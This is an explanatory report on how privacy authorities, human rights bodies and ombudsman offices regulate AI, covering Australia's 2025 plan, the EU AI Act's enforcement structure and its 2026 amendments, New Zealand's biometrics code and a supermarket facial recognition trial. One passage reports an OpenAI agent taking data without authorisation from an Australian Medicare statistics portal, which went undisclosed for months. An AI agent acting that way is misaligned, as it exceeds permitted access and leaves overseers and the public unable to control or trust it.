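# How privacy commissioners, human rights commissions and ombudsman offices regulate AI

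## What are these offices, and why do they deal with AI?

Privacy commissioners, human rights commissions and ombudsman offices are statutory offices, which means that a legislature creates them by law and they work independently of the government of the day. They hear complaints about misused records, discrimination and bad administration. Legislatures gave most of them this job before modern AI existed, but AI systems now handle many of the records and help make many of the decisions that people complain about. In a country with no dedicated AI regulator, these offices are among the few public bodies that can take up a complaint about an AI system.

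### Three families of office

A privacy authority enforces the law on personal information, meaning information about an identifiable person. Europeans usually call it a data protection authority. Australia's is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces the Privacy Act 1988. It serves anyone whose details a company or federal agency holds, and its original job was to regulate who could collect files on people, for what purpose, and who else could see them.

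Human rights bodies have a wider and vaguer job. Greece's National Commission for Human Rights advises the state on rights, and has also submitted its own arguments to the European Court of Human Rights in other people's cases. This group includes equality bodies, which deal with discrimination by employers, landlords, shops and public agencies.

An ombudsman office investigates complaints about public administration. The Ombudsman of Montreal, for example, serves people who think the city has treated them unfairly. Complaining is free, and the office can usually only recommend a remedy. More than 140 states have an ombudsman at national, regional or local level.

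The names of these offices don't reliably show what each one does. Of the 36 European states with an internationally accredited human rights institution, 23, including Poland and Spain, have one that also serves as ombudsman, according to the Council of Europe's *CDDH Report on its examination of the implementation of Recommendation CM/Rec(2019)6* (2026). Someone in Poland who suspects that a welfare agency's software is both unfair and discriminatory can take both complaints to one office, whereas Greece has two separate institutions.

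### What independence means in practice

The independence of these offices depends mostly on who appoints the head, who can remove that person and who controls the budget. Two international texts set the standard. Under the Paris Principles, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights* (1993), a national human rights institution should have a broad mandate written into law, adequate funding of its own and members with fixed terms. The Venice Principles, formally the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), cover ombudsman offices in more detail. Under them, parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, and no authority may give the ombudsman instructions.

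The Venice text's detailed rules aim to protect ombudsmen from political pressure. An ombudsman's term should be longer than that of the appointing body, and preferably a single term of at least seven years, so that ombudsmen don't have to please the current majority to keep their jobs. Only incapacity or misconduct can justify removal, and removal must require at least as large a majority as election. Parliament may not cut the office's budget during the year unless it also cuts the budgets of other state institutions.

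Neither text binds states, but a global alliance of human rights institutions grades its members on compliance with the Paris Principles. In Europe, 29 institutions hold an A grade (full compliance) and seven hold a B. Ombudsman offices have no equivalent system. Nadine Mailloux, the Ombudsman of Montreal and president of the International Ombudsman Institute, asked for one at a UN meeting in May 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *High-Level Panel on Ombudsman Institutions* (2026). Neither text covers privacy authorities unless they also serve as a human rights institution or ombudsman. Their independence depends on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and on local statute elsewhere.

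Practice falls well short of the standards. The Council of Europe found that the accrediting committee has told over 70 percent of Europe's accredited human rights institutions to fix how they select and appoint their leaders, and around a quarter face intimidation, harassment or threats. The most common complaint is a lack of money. Armenia has a constitutional law against cutting its Human Rights Defender's budget, but more than two thirds of Council of Europe states report some shortage of resources. Mailloux described how a government can underfund an office so that it stays open but never finishes the major inquiry or publishes the report on a systemic failure. This matters particularly for AI because a government often both uses the system under investigation and strongly supports the industry that supplies it.

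### How AI cases reached them

These offices came to deal with AI mainly through technology-neutral laws, which apply to conduct whatever technology is used. For example, when a shop adds facial recognition to its security cameras, the software turns each customer's face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watch list. To apply the Privacy Act, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) has to decide whether those numbers are information about an identifiable person and whether the shop collected them lawfully, but not whether the software counts as AI. The OAIC has made decisions about facial recognition at the retailers Bunnings and Kmart. White & Case's *IP IT year in review infographic* (2025) also lists OAIC guidance on using data to train AI models, which followed inquiries into I-MED, a radiology company.

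Discrimination law and the law of good administration work in a similar way. An equality body asks whether an employer treated a candidate worse because of, say, her ethnicity, and a scoring program is one way an employer can do that. An ombudsman asks whether an agency decided a claim fairly. Under the Venice Principles, the ombudsman's mandate covers public services even when private companies provide them, so an agency cannot avoid scrutiny by buying its decision software, or the whole service, from a company.

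Offices that wait for complaints may not hear from people who don't know that AI affected them. Mailloux gave the UN meeting the example of a woman who gets a letter ending her housing or benefits, and who may never learn whether a civil servant or a predictive model made the decision. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported the same problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, and that the systems are opaque even to those who do. Mailloux argued that an ombudsman should examine whole systems, including their logic and biases, instead of single decisions. The Venice Principles allow this by giving an ombudsman the power to open an investigation without a complaint, known as an own-motion investigation.

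### Australia's choice in 2025

Governments have also sent AI cases to existing offices by declining to create a new one. Australia considered tougher rules for high-risk uses of AI and a dedicated act like the European Union's, then dropped both. The Star's *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported the change on 2 December 2025, the day the government released its National AI Plan. The plan's chapter on risk, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, says that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Each regulator would keep responsibility for AI harms in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would advise the regulators, and they would tell it about gaps in the law.

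The case for leaving AI to existing regulators is stronger than its critics tend to allow. AI is used in medical devices, bank lending, hiring and retail, and the people who understand the harms in each of those fields already work for the regulators there. Australia's medicines regulator, for example, already oversees AI in medical device software. A single new AI office would have to learn every field from scratch. The government also had some evidence that existing laws can cover AI, since a Treasury review found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for ordinary ones, with only minor points to clarify. In its reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which are also general-purpose technologies. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University,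 welcomed an approach that finds and fills gaps in the law, given how varied the uses of AI are.

Critics made several objections, some stronger than others. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, complained in IT Brief Australia's *Australia's AI plan criticised for business focus over safety & rights* (2025) that privacy, consumer and workplace laws mostly operate after the harm. That is broadly true, but it is also true of much law that people are content with, and it matters most where the harm is large or irreversible. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, called the reliance on older legislation "a structural gamble", because some risks cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security, and no single regulator covers all of these areas. The British committee found the same problem in its own country, where many regulators have some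 responsibility for AI harms but nobody coordinates them, leaving people unable to get redress. It added that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, so the law does not reach the companies that shape those systems.

Another critic of the plan told IDM that it was like regulating drones with road rules, since AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. This is the most fundamental objection, because it concerns what the regulators focus on. If nearly all the harm from AI happens when an organisation uses it on people, regulators who know those organisations are well placed and the government was probably right. But knowing about banks and hospitals does not help much if a good part of the danger comes from what the most capable models can do, whoever uses them.

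### The model layer and the application layer

Suppose an AI company trains a large language model, and a city housing department buys a tool built on it that ranks applications for flats. The model layer is the trained model with all its abilities, which include summarising an application form and may include finding weaknesses in software. The application layer is the ranking tool, which consists of the instructions its makers gave the model, the files the city feeds into it, and the way housing officers use the scores.

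Suppose the tool pushes applicants with foreign names down the list. A human rights body or an ombudsman office then has something to investigate, because there is an identifiable public body, a decision and a person who lost out. If the same model could also help an intruder break into the city's computers, neither office would have obvious grounds to investigate that ability. The model would have it whether or not any city bought the tool, no applicant would have a grievance about it, and no agency would have made a decision.

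The Australian Government made nearly the same distinction between "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how its developers build and train it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the system. It left downstream harms to the existing regulators and gave upstream risks to the AI Safety Institute, which can test, publish and advise.

The three families of office are, roughly, strongest on applications, but they can also reach some activity at the model layer, mostly where personal information is involved. Developers train models on text and images that often contain personal information, and the I-MED inquiries suggest that privacy law can apply to this. Bias in the housing tool might also come from the model, in which case the city can stop using the tool but only the developer can fix the cause.

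The Australian arrangement faced a test within a year. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI took information without authorisation from a government portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The older offices were also poorly suited to deal with it, because nobody had used AI to make a decision about a citizen.

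By then the government was already changing course. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised legislated national AI standards, with a bill expected in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* (2026) quoted Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney, who was not surprised and thought that voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". On 10 November Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would be able to penalise frontier AI companies (those with the most capable models) that breach mandatory security and safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the testing.

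This is a partial reversal, because the new regulator is for frontier companies and their models. For ordinary uses of AI, the Australian government still plans to work largely through existing law. Its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, from July, proposed updating the Privacy Act, considering changes to consumer law, and writing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. In early December 2026 the regulator was still only a plan, so Australia was relying on the arrangement it chose in 2025.

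### What counts as a de facto AI regulator

A de facto AI regulator is an office that changes how AI is built or used through powers from a law with another aim, such as privacy, equality or good administration. It might, for example, lead a retailer to switch off its cameras or a ministry to rewrite its scoring rules.

Australia's planned safety regulator does not meet the first part, since parliament would create it specifically for AI. The AI Safety Institute does not meet it either, and although it can advise regulators and publish research, it has no power to make a company do anything. An ombudsman, commission or privacy authority also does not count if it only gives speeches about the dangers of algorithms, publishes principles nobody acts on, or uses AI to sort its own mail.

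This report also includes some offices outside the three families. One is Australia's eSafety Commissioner, an online safety regulator set up in 2015. It is included because the government relies on enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021 to deal with some AI-related harms.

The classification is harder in the European Union. The AI Act has given some human rights institutions new monitoring roles, often without the funding to match, according to the Council of Europe. An institution is an AI regulator in the plain sense when it uses powers from the Act, and a de facto one when it takes up a discrimination complaint about the same software under equality law. The label therefore depends on which statute the office relied on in a given case.

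## What can each kind of office legally do?

An office can do only what its statute allows, and offices with similar titles can have very different powers. When a company mishandles its customers' records, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner can order it to fix the problem but cannot seek a civil fine. Ireland's Data Protection Commission can fine the same company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

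### From advice to fines

In the case of the city housing department that uses AI to rank applicants for flats, the least an office can do is advise the city or the legislature on such tools. An office can also publish guidance for everyone. A privacy authority, for example, might explain how it thinks the law applies to scoring software. Guidance isn't binding, but a department that ignores it can guess how the office will respond to the next complaint. In conciliation, the office helps a rejected applicant and the department seek a settlement, perhaps a fresh decision or a payment. Settlements are usually private, so one applicant may get a flat while the tool keeps ranking everyone else as before.

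An own-motion investigation goes further than any of these, but how much it uncovers depends largely on whether the office can compel documents. This power matters more than usual with AI, because a rejection letter rarely explains how the software scored the person, and the useful evidence, such as the instructions to the model and the test results, is held by the department or its supplier. An audit is a broader inspection of how an organisation handles its records, and in many countries the office can carry one out without suspecting a breach.

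Public findings name the department and explain what went wrong. An ombudsman office usually has no stronger power, so it relies on embarrassment and parliamentary interest. A binding order can force the department to switch off the tool or delete data, and a fine penalizes it for what it has already done.

Courts play different roles for different offices. Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner cannot issue orders against companies, so he has to ask the Federal Court for one, and the court considers the case afresh. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights cannot stop discrimination itself either, but it can ask a court to rule against it. The Irish and British regulators mostly go to court when companies challenge their decisions.

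The table compares nine offices. It leaves out the power to compel documents, because all nine have it in some form. Where a cell gives both an amount and a percentage of turnover, the higher figure is the limit.

| Office and main statute | Can start a case without a complaint | Compulsory audit | Binding order | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Privacy Commissioner (Privacy Act 2020) | Yes | No | Yes, a compliance notice | No civil fines; NZ$10,000 for a few criminal offences |
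| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (Privacy Act 1988) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a court has to enforce it | A$50 million or more, from a court |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada (Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act) | Yes, on reasonable grounds | Yes, on reasonable grounds | No | No civil fines; C$100,000 for a few criminal offences |
| Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information (private-sector privacy act) | Yes | Yes | Yes | C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover from the office; C$25 million or 4% from a court |
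| Ireland's Data Protection Commission (GDPR, Data Protection Act 2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office (UK GDPR, Data Protection Act 2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (its founding act of 2011) | Yes, for systematic discrimination | No | No | None |
| Australian Human Rights Commission (its founding act of 1986) | Yes, on some subjects | No | Only on employers' duty to prevent sex discrimination and harassment | None |
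| Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia (Ombudsman Act 1976) | Yes | Only of covert police powers | No | None |

The Australian limit can rise well above A$50 million. For a serious breach, a court can order a company to pay up to three times the benefit it gained or, if the court cannot work out the benefit, up to 30 percent of its turnover over the period of the breach. In Ireland the regulator sets the fine, but a court has to confirm it before the company must pay.

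The powers of the two Canadian offices in the table differ as much as those of any two countries. Quebec's office can order a company to change its practices and fine it if it doesn't, while the federal commissioner can only make recommendations, publish findings, sign an agreement with the company or go to court. Canadian offices often investigate together, as they did with ChatGPT, though the outcomes in that case differed.

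No human rights body or ombudsman office in the table can fine anyone. Under their statutes, they mostly settle or explain disputes. That may suit an applicant who wants a new decision, but it gives an office little power over a software supplier that refuses to change its product.

### What lets an office open a case

Whether an office can take up an AI matter usually depends on whether personal information is involved, whether the system affects a protected characteristic or right, whether a public body acted, and whether someone complained or suffered harm, though no office requires all four conditions.

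Privacy authorities can act only when personal information is involved. AI systems that assess people, such as facial recognition and credit scoring, nearly always use it, but a tool that predicts which apartment blocks will need new boilers may not. The statute must also cover the organisation. Australia's Privacy Act, for example, has long exempted most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less, so a small start-up can sometimes do things with personal information that a bank can't.

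Human rights bodies usually need a case to involve a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, sex, disability or age, and a setting that discrimination law covers, such as work, housing or services. The housing tool meets both conditions if it ranks applicants with foreign names lower. If its ranking errors are random, the tool may still be unlawful, but an equality body will struggle to call it discriminatory. A body with a wider human rights mandate can comment on it anyway.

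An ombudsman office handles matters that concern a public service, whoever delivers it. The office can act if an agency applies its own rules wrongly or cannot explain a decision, even if an AI tool used no personal information and harmed no protected group. A private landlord's use of the same tool is normally outside the office's mandate.

New Zealand's commissioner can start an investigation over systemic concerns without waiting for a complaint, according to the legal guide *Doing Business In* (Ashby, Bowers and colleagues, 2026). The other eight offices can do something similar, but what they can achieve partly depends on whether they are acting on a complaint or on their own initiative. The Australian Human Rights Commission conciliates only when an affected person complains, and if conciliation fails, the complainant has to sue. The Dutch institute needs a request before it judges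 an individual case, and reserves its power to act on its own initiative for discrimination that looks systematic.

New Zealand's privacy commissioner can issue a compliance notice without proving that anyone was harmed, although a person who wants a remedy for misuse of their information generally has to show loss, damage or significant humiliation. This power is useful for regulating AI because the effect of a biased score on one person can be small or impossible to trace, even when the system is plainly breaking the rules.

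The housing tool could meet every condition at once, and an applicant might reasonably approach a privacy authority, an equality body and an ombudsman office about it.

### Market surveillance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these offices another way to regulate AI. It sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its duties on the makers and users of high-risk ones, such as software that employers, police or border agencies use to assess people. Its enforcement model comes from product safety law, where a market surveillance authority checks that goods on sale meet the rules. Pinto's study of the national arrangements, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025), describes such an authority's work on AI as overseeing systems on the national market, investigating non-compliance and handling complaints and incident reports.

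A privacy authority that takes on this job can examine AI systems that use no personal information, which data protection law alone would not allow. It also gains access to larger fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices under the Act, compared with €20 million or 4 percent under the GDPR.

Article 70 required every member state to name, by 2 August 2025, at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Governments could mostly choose which offices to name, but for law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes, Article 74 requires them to name either the privacy authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including independence. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, recommended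 that states go further by putting privacy authorities in charge of high-risk systems and making them the single point of contact, the office that deals with the public and with other countries' authorities.

Governments followed this advice only in part. As of 23 July 2025, Pinto had found plans for 14 states. Nine gave the privacy authority a market surveillance role: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left theirs out. Some of these plans were provisional. Bulgaria's was only a small opposition-style proposal, and Germany's predated an election. France later named its privacy authority, the CNIL, for 15 areas of AI use, in a scheme with 17 market surveillance authorities. Ireland also divided the work among about 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025), including the Data Protection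 Commission.

Germany's choice caused the sharpest dispute. A draft law gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. The federal and state privacy authorities called this a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". They also objected to the government's argument that privacy authorities focus mainly on fundamental rights and so might hold back innovation. The Federal Network Agency is a defensible choice, because much of market surveillance concerns accuracy, robustness and technical documentation, in which privacy authorities have no special expertise. But the government's argument is odd, given that protecting fundamental rights is one of the AI Act's own aims. Pinto observes that Germany's privacy authorities are cautious and demanding about AI, while the French authority, which did get the role, is on cooperative terms with business. Governments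 may have chosen partly according to which regulator's approach they preferred.

A privacy authority that loses this contest keeps its existing powers. Wiewiórowski (2026), speaking as European Data Protection Supervisor, stressed in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament, that the Act doesn't change them. Privacy authorities can still investigate any AI system that processes personal information, including the many that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

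Many states were also slow to set up the arrangements. In March 2026 the Commission's list had single points of contact for only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found on 17 June 2026 that the national authorities were clear in nine states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. The law firm CMS puts the number of market surveillance authorities across the EU at about 2,000, since existing product regulators count too (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). It can be hard to tell where a country stands. Pinto lists Denmark as one of only two states that legally named their authorities on time, but a year later *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a story in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that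 the country still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints.

### Documents for rights bodies, and a supervisor with three jobs

Article 77 of the Act is for offices that protect fundamental rights, whether or not they have a market surveillance role. As originally written, it let them request the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and ask the market surveillance authority to test a system when the documents were not enough. An equality body could use it to read the technical file for hiring software. For offices without audit power, such as the Dutch institute, this may be the most useful provision in the Act.

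States had until 2 November 2024 to publish their lists of these bodies. Italy had still not done so in August 2025, but all 27 states had by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. This was easier than naming market surveillance authorities, because states only had to identify existing offices, not decide which ministry's agency would get new powers.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, whose office is the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, has three roles at once. Wiewiórowski described them to the parliamentarians:

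- As market surveillance authority, the Supervisor polices the AI systems that EU institutions use, and can fine the institutions, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act* confirms.
- As a notified body, the Supervisor assesses certain biometric systems, including emotion recognition, before EU institutions put them to use.
- As a data protection authority, the Supervisor continues to oversee how the institutions handle personal information.

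Combining these roles is awkward because the same office could certify an emotion recognition system, later have to decide whether it breaks the AI Act, and then investigate its use of personal information. The EU-level list of rights bodies under Article 77 includes the Supervisor, along with the European Ombudsman and the authority that oversees European political parties, so one part of the Supervisor's office may have to request documents from another. Wiewiórowski had put the AI Act staff in a separate unit and was considering new rules of procedure for dealings between the two sides. These measures address the flow of information, but both units still report to the same person.

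So far the Supervisor has relied on persuasion. Before the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, the office wrote to the EU institutions asking them to look for prohibited practices, stop any they found and report back. None reported finding any. A voluntary survey of the institutions' AI systems found that potentially high-risk uses were most common in employment and in security, justice and border matters.

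### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and gave the European Commission's AI Office more to supervise. The office already had sole charge of general-purpose models. Under the Act, it now also has sole charge of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, including critical infrastructure, police and border agencies, and the courts.

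Suppose a Dutch employer uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants. Under the amended Act, OpenAI answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT because it made both the model and the product. The employer still answers to the Dutch authorities because it is a separate organisation using the system. If a Dutch start-up had built the ranking tool on OpenAI's model, it would also answer to the Dutch authorities. A privacy authority with a market surveillance role therefore has no direct power under the AI Act over some of the best-known AI products. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request to act, through the national single point of contact, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. A state that hasn't set up a contact point appears to have no way of sending such a request.

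The GDPR still applies in full to the same products, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission can investigate how a chatbot's maker uses personal information. Its authority over these companies comes from the GDPR rather than the act written specifically for AI.

There is a good argument for concentrating supervision, since 27 countries would otherwise examine the same chatbot separately. But the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office may be hard to apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents blur this division and could delay intervention. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and act on behalf of a third, and each company could plausibly fall under a different regulator.

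The amendments also rewrote Article 77. Rights bodies now request documents from the market surveillance authority instead of the company, and the authority must, if necessary, obtain them from the company without undue delay. This works badly where that authority doesn't yet exist. However, the new wording covers information as well as documentation, and no longer limits the power to high-risk systems. Any office that can demand documents directly under another law keeps that power. Privacy authorities therefore lose very little from the change, which matters most to equality bodies whose own statutes give them weak powers over private companies.

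Equality bodies will have little to request for some time, because the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason the EU gave was the delay in setting up national authorities. Systems for public authorities that are already on the market have until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. An equality body that wants to investigate an existing benefits system before then will mostly have to use its older powers.

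Some changes help the older offices. Developers and users of almost any AI system may now process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Act previously allowed this only for makers of high-risk systems. This makes it harder for an organisation that an equality body accuses of discrimination to claim that privacy law stopped it from checking for bias. National authorities that run sandboxes, where companies test new AI under supervision, must also involve the privacy authority when a test uses personal information, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

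### New Zealand's argument about fines

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, has one of the weaker sets of powers among the privacy authorities in the table. In April 2026 he backed a public petition for tougher enforcement. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Submission on the Petition of Katja Feldtmann* (2026) argued that organisations need to face significant fines and real consequences, and pointed to Australia's multimillion-dollar penalties. The office had been making a similar case to Parliament since at least 2018.

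Webster's proposal has three parts: a power to audit organisations, small infringement fines for lesser breaches, and a power to ask the courts for large fines in serious cases. He can already issue compliance notices, but these cannot attract civil penalties, according to *The OPC's Phase 1 Inquiry* by the law firm Buddle Findlay. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that Webster told a parliamentary committee in 2025 that some organisations "simply don't care" about privacy. If he is right, advice and guidance will have little effect on those organisations.

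A breach at the health company MediMap gave the campaign some momentum. IAPP's *Calls to strengthen New Zealand's Privacy Act grow* reported that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon spoke of the need for stronger cybersecurity laws, and that the government published a new cybersecurity strategy on 27 February 2026. According to Buddle Findlay's *Where is New Zealand heading with cyber security* (2026), the accompanying action plan requires the Ministry of Justice to advise on ways to make organisations protect personal information, possibly including civil penalties. The plan does not put forward a bill.

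Webster made the point again on 25 November 2026, in a statement published by LiveNews.co.nz as *When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (2026). He said AI was raising the stakes, and that organisations often think about privacy only after they have bought the technology or collected the data. His office's 2026 survey found that 73 percent of New Zealanders support large court-ordered fines for serious breaches, 70 percent support an audit power and 67 percent support small infringement fines. In March 2025, about three quarters supported each measure, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Act 2020 turns 5* (2025). A year of well-publicised breaches doesn't seem to have increased support.

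There are reasonable arguments against stronger sanctions. Many organisations that break privacy law are small and disorganised rather than indifferent. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) mentions a growing number of small and medium-sized organisations that have no proper privacy policies or no privacy officer. A firm with ten staff probably needs a template and some advice by phone more than the threat of a penalty. Fining a government department mostly moves public money from one account to another. An office that relies on organisations to report their own breaches may also receive fewer reports, or have to deal more with lawyers, once a report can lead to a large fine.

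Australia's experience also suggests that a high maximum penalty takes a long time to have any effect. Parliament raised the maximum to A$50 million in December 2022, but no court imposed a civil penalty under the Privacy Act until October 2025, when Australian Clinical Labs had to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach that predated the increase.

These objections are strongest against large fines, and Webster's plan partly answers them by leaving large penalties to the courts and allowing small infringement fines, which could suit small firms. The objections are much weaker against the audit power, which is probably the more valuable part of the package for AI. People whom a scoring system has marked down are unlikely to complain or report a breach, because they can't see that anything has gone wrong. An auditor could find the problem by examining the system, and many organisations might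 fix it once told.

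## How do codes of practice and guidance become rules for AI?

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner cannot seek civil fines, but he can write binding rules for a particular technology. The Privacy Act 2020 sets out 13 general principles for personal information. Section 32 lets the commissioner issue a code of practice that changes how those principles apply to a type of information, an activity or an industry. A code can be stricter or looser than the principles, and an organisation that breaks it has broken the Act. Guidance is not binding, so an organisation that reads the law differently can defend its view before a tribunal.

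The commissioner, Michael Webster, has issued both a code of practice and guidance on biometrics, meaning software that recognises people, or infers things about them, from their faces, voices, gait or other physical features. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) is probably the clearest example of a privacy authority writing binding rules for an AI technology.

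### Four years of drafts

The Act already applied to facial recognition, but Webster thought it lacked detail on the subject, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand releases Biometrics Code for public consultation*. IAPP traces the work to a position paper of October 2021. Webster announced in November 2023 that he would write a code, and his office released an early draft in April 2024 and a revised one in December 2024. The Act requires him to give public notice of a planned code and hear from the people it would affect. The final text differed little from the December draft, according to the law firm Russell McVeagh in *New Biometrics Code to come into effect in November 2025*.

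Webster issued the code on 21 July 2025. It took effect on 3 November 2025 for new uses of biometrics, while organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. He amended it in March 2026, after Parliament added a duty to tell people when an organisation gets their information from someone else. He must start a full review by 3 November 2028.

A person who thinks an organisation has broken the code can complain to the commissioner's office, which investigates and tries to settle the complaint. If that fails, the complainant can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages for the kinds of harm the Act recognises. The office can also issue a compliance notice, as it can for any other breach of the Act.

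### What the code requires

The code covers software that matches a face against a list, checks that a traveller is the person in the passport, or works out something about a person, such as mood, health or ethnicity. It does not cover a guard who watches screens without such software, or personal devices such as fitness trackers. Health agencies follow a separate code for health information, and the intelligence services are exempt from some of the rules.

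Under rule 1, an organisation can collect biometric information only if it meets four conditions:

- The processing serves a lawful purpose connected with the organisation's work.
- The processing is necessary, which means that it works and that no alternative with less privacy risk would reasonably work as well.
- The organisation has put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The organisation believes, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to its likely impact on people.

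The wording of the last condition gives organisations some discretion. Necessity is a matter of fact, so a retailer whose cameras don't work is in breach even if it sincerely believes they do. On proportionality, the commissioner can't find a breach merely because he would have struck a different balance. He has to show that the retailer had no reasonable grounds for its view.

To judge proportionality, the organisation weighs the benefit against the privacy risk and considers the cultural effects on Māori. Privacy risks include misidentifying people from some ethnic groups more often than others, later using the data for new purposes, and the loss of places where people could expect not to be monitored. A public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people whose faces the system scans, must outweigh the risk, while a private benefit to the organisation must outweigh it "to a substantial degree".

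An organisation that can't yet prove necessity may run a trial of up to six months, which it can extend once by another six. It doesn't have to prove necessity until the trial ends, but the safeguards and the proportionality assessment must be in place from the first day.

Under Rule 3, by the time the camera captures a face, the organisation must have told people clearly that it is collecting biometric information, for what specific purpose, and whether they have an alternative. It can give other details, such as how long it keeps the data and how to complain, afterwards if giving them earlier isn't practicable. It also has to tell people where they can see its proportionality assessment, or whether they can ask for a copy.

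Rule 10 bans most attempts to infer things about people from their bodies. A shop can't use its cameras to guess customers' ethnicity and choose advertisements to match, and an employer can't use software that infers a job applicant's personality from her voice. The rule allows monitoring of fatigue and attention to reduce a safety risk, so a trucking company can use a dashboard camera to detect drowsiness, but not to find out whether the driver is unhappy. Organisations can estimate a person's age, and can infer health information with the person's express authorisation. There are also narrow exceptions for disability access, serious threats to safety and research with ethical approval, which cover emotions and protected characteristics too.

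The same rule limits the reuse of old data. A company can't run facial recognition on ordinary camera footage it already has unless it meets much the same conditions that apply to collecting new data.

### The Foodstuffs trial

The commissioner had tested some of these ideas on a real system before he finished the code. Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 supermarkets, ran facial recognition in 25 of them from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Webster, who had recommended the trial, monitored it and then judged whether it complied with the Privacy Act.

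Each store kept its own watchlist of people who had been violent or abusive there or had stolen expensive goods, and their accomplices. The software checked the face of everyone who came in against the list. If it found no match, it deleted the image within a minute. If it found one, it alerted staff, and two trained employees had to agree on the match before anyone acted. Staff could not put children or people they considered vulnerable on the list.

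The totals below come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, except the number of misidentified shoppers, which is from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*.

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face scans, including repeat visits | 225,972,004 | |
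| Alerts | 1,742 | 1 in about 130,000 scans |
| Alerts that staff confirmed | 1,208 | 69% of alerts |
| Alerts that staff did not confirm | 534 | 31% of alerts |
| Shoppers whom staff approached after misidentifying them | 9 | 0.5% of alerts |

If every unconfirmed alert was a mistake, about three in ten alerts were false. The true share may be a little lower, since staff could have failed to confirm some genuine matches. But the software raised only about one false alarm for every 420,000 faces it scanned. Almost nobody who walks into a supermarket is on its watchlist, so even a very accurate system will have a large share of false alarms among its few alerts.

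Staff caught most of the errors, so their records matter. Mary Sagen examined the records in a guest post for a civil liberties group, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. Quoting the full inquiry report, she noted up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without the double check, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the notes were too poor to tell whether the check had worked. Her total of 117 "potential" failures is therefore an upper limit, and the real number is unknown.

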